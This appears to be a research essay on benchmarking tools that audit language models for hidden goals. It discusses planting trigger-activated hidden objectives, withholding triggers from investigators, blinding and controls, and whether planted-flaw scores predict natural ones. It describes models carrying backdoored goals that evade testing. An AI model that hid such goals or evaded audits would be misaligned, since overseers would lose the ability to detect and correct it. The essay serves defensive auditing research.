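### Hidden goals that no behaviour reveals

If an ordinary model had a hidden goal but behaved perfectly in every test, researchers would have no record of planting the goal and no behaviour to check. They could not use any test suite to determine whether a tool was right about the goal.

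Researchers can get closer by planting a goal that affects behaviour only when a trigger is present, and not telling the investigator the trigger. The model then behaves normally on almost everything the investigator tries, but the researchers can use the trigger to confirm the flaw is there. Such goals belong among the hard planted flaws. As in Anthropic's auditing game, the training should leave out some behaviours the goal would produce, so that researchers can check whether the model has learned more than the behaviours it was trained on.

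Even a good record on such models doesn't show how often a tool finds natural goals. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a released model has a hidden goal. A tool that finds half of all planted dormant goals and flags 5% of clean models doesn't flag this one. If the tool is equally good at finding natural goals, the auditor's estimate should fall to 5.5%. If it finds only a tenth of natural goals, the estimate should fall only to 9.5%. The suite can't measure the tool's success on natural goals, so the auditor can't tell which figure is closer. The auditor can safely report only that a tool with a known record on planted goals found nothing.

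### Controls

Most of the controls come from published work. Szablewski and colleagues match expression rates and check whether the behaviour leaks into irrelevant conversations. On prompts that shouldn't elicit it, their trained models showed the behaviour 0.14% of the time on average, compared with 0.02% for models without it.

Wang and colleagues recommend health checks and list 11 earlier projects that built model organisms. All 11 reported how often their models showed the target behaviour, but only four explicitly reported tests of general knowledge, and none reported a full test of chat quality.

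Investigators should not know which flaw they are looking for. Szablewski and colleagues used a blinded investigator for activation oracles and steering, but scored the logit lens by directly measuring the probability it gave to words related to the behaviour. A high score of this kind means the right words were present, but an auditor might still not have picked them out from all the others. Both kinds of score are useful, but researchers shouldn't rank tools by comparing one kind with the other.

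Sheshadri et al. and Karvonen et al. both compare an agent using each tool with the same agent working without it. The comparison would be fairer if the agent without the tool could collect as much output from the target. In *AuditBench*, the agent's limit of 25,000 tokens didn't include tool output, and a single call to a scaffolded tool could return responses to up to 100 prompts. Part of these tools' advantage may therefore come from giving the agent more responses.

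Szablewski and colleagues also compare results with and without a reference model. A suite should make the same comparison for every tool that can run with or without one.

Researchers shouldn't test a tool on the targets they used to tune it. Casademunt and colleagues kept their ten tuning questions separate from the test questions. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on models with six of the 14 behaviours, then reported results for those six along with the others. A stricter suite would hold out entire behaviours and planting methods. Its designers would also keep some targets secret, as the organisers of the 2024 trojan competition did with four of their triggers, and replace those targets once many teams had tried them.

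Sheshadri et al. and Szablewski et al. both advise varying the training methods. Four other proposals are new: matching a claim to each kind of target, withholding the triggers of planted goals, giving the baseline an equal amount of output, and not averaging the scores.

### Three tools with the same average

Suppose researchers test three tools on 20 targets of each kind. The planted and semi-natural targets are flaws to identify. The natural targets are censorship questions, scored by the share of facts recovered. These invented figures give each tool's uplift in percentage points. All three tools flag 5% of clean models.

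| Target | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy planted | 46 | 1 | 12 |
| Hard planted | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| Semi-natural | 0 | 2 | 13 |
| Natural | 1 | 45 | 12 |
| Average | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Tool A finds easy planted flaws and almost nothing else. Researchers can claim at most that it extracts some information from models with flaws planted in that way. With the probabilities from the worked example, finding an easy flaw raises an auditor's confidence that the tool would find a natural hidden objective from 30% to 37%. If the two results are otherwise independent, missing a hard flaw then lowers that confidence to 29%.

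Tool B misses the easy planted flaws even though the models, the investigator and the prompts have passed every check. With the figures used earlier for a well-checked test, this lowers the auditor's confidence to 12.5%. Its high score on natural targets does little to change that, because the investigator already knew what to ask about. At most, the results show that Tool B helps people extract withheld facts about a subject they have already chosen. That could be very useful, but an auditor shouldn't rely on it to discover an unknown flaw.

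Tool C shows a small uplift on every kind of target. If its uplift varies between targets with a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error on 20 targets is about 12 points, so its true uplift on any one kind could be close to zero. Over all 80 targets, the margin falls to less than 6 points. The strongest claim these results support is that the tool gives a small but real benefit on a range of targets, including some that nobody planted. Its success doesn't seem to depend on how a flaw arose, though this doesn't mean it would find a hidden objective in a frontier model. An auditor who has an ordinary model and doesn't know what is wrong with it should choose Tool C.

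The average hides these differences and combines two different achievements, identifying an unknown flaw and recovering a fact. Changing the mix of targets could put any of the three tools first. Tool A would rank first if easy planted flaws got half the weight, Tool B if natural behaviours did, and Tool C if hard planted flaws did.

### Testing whether planted scores predict natural ones

If planted scores reliably predicted natural ones, researchers could do most of their testing on planted flaws, which are easier to produce in large numbers. To find out, they could run the same tools on both, rank the tools by uplift on each, and calculate the rank correlation. With $n$ tools and no ties, this is

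$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a tool's two ranks. A value of 1 means that the rankings are identical, and 0 means that one doesn't help to predict the other. Researchers would need to include tools that failed the screen, or they would learn only how the surviving tools compare.

With a dozen tools, a correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.88, so planted scores could be an excellent guide or almost useless. With 50 tools, the interval would still run from about 0.38 to 0.76. Different versions of one tool also shouldn't count as separate tools, and *AuditBench*'s 12 include three pairs that differ only in scaffolding.

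Noise in the scores makes the correlation look weaker than it is. If $R_P$ and $R_N$ are the reliabilities of the planted and natural scores, meaning how closely each would agree with a repeat of the same test on new targets, then

$$\rho_{\text{observed}}\approx\rho_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_P R_N}.$$

If both measures had a reliability of 0.7, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as about 0.56. Adding targets would reduce this gap but would not make up for the shortage of tools.

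Software engineers have studied a similar question, whether artificial faults can stand in for real ones. They often measure how well a set of tests catches bugs by making small changes to a program, called mutants, and counting how many the tests detect. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, used 230,000 mutants and 357 real faults from five Java programs. Sets of tests that detected more mutants also tended to detect more real faults, even when the researchers controlled for how much of the code the tests covered. But 17% of the real faults, most of which involved a faulty algorithm, had no obvious kind of mutant that could substitute for them. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, noted that larger sets of tests detect more of both mutants and real faults.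 When they controlled for size, the correlation became weak, although tests with the highest mutant scores were still significantly better at finding real faults. Andrews (2005) concluded that mutants resembled real faults, but that faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) raises the possibility that mutants are spread more evenly through a program than real faults, which could change how testing techniques compare.

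For interpretability tools, the amount of output that an investigator sees could have the same effect as the size of a set of tests. A tool that collects thousands of responses may do well on both planted and natural targets just because it collects so many. Researchers can estimate how much of the correlation remains after allowing for this budget $B$:

$$\rho_{PN\cdot B}=\frac{\rho_{PN}-\rho_{PB}\,\rho_{NB}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{PB}^2)(1-\rho_{NB}^2)}}.$$

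If planted and natural scores correlate at 0.6 with each other and each correlates at 0.7 with the budget, the correlation between them falls to 0.22 after controlling for budget. Giving every tool the same budget would be better, since a dozen tools are too few to estimate this adjustment well.

Published results allow a rough comparison of how two black-box techniques perform on planted and natural targets. Having the target continue raw text worked very well on censored models, and the scaffolded version was the best tool on *AuditBench*. Having the target write the user's messages was the second-best tool on *AuditBench* when scaffolded, but it made the censored Qwen models less honest than usual. The smaller Qwen model wrote very short messages that revealed hardly any facts, while the larger one usually went on to answer its own message, and the answer was almost always still censored.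 This second technique therefore did well on planted flaws but failed on behaviour that no researcher had planted. The comparison doesn't settle whether planted scores predict natural ones, because the tasks were different and *AuditBench* had a second model write varied inputs.
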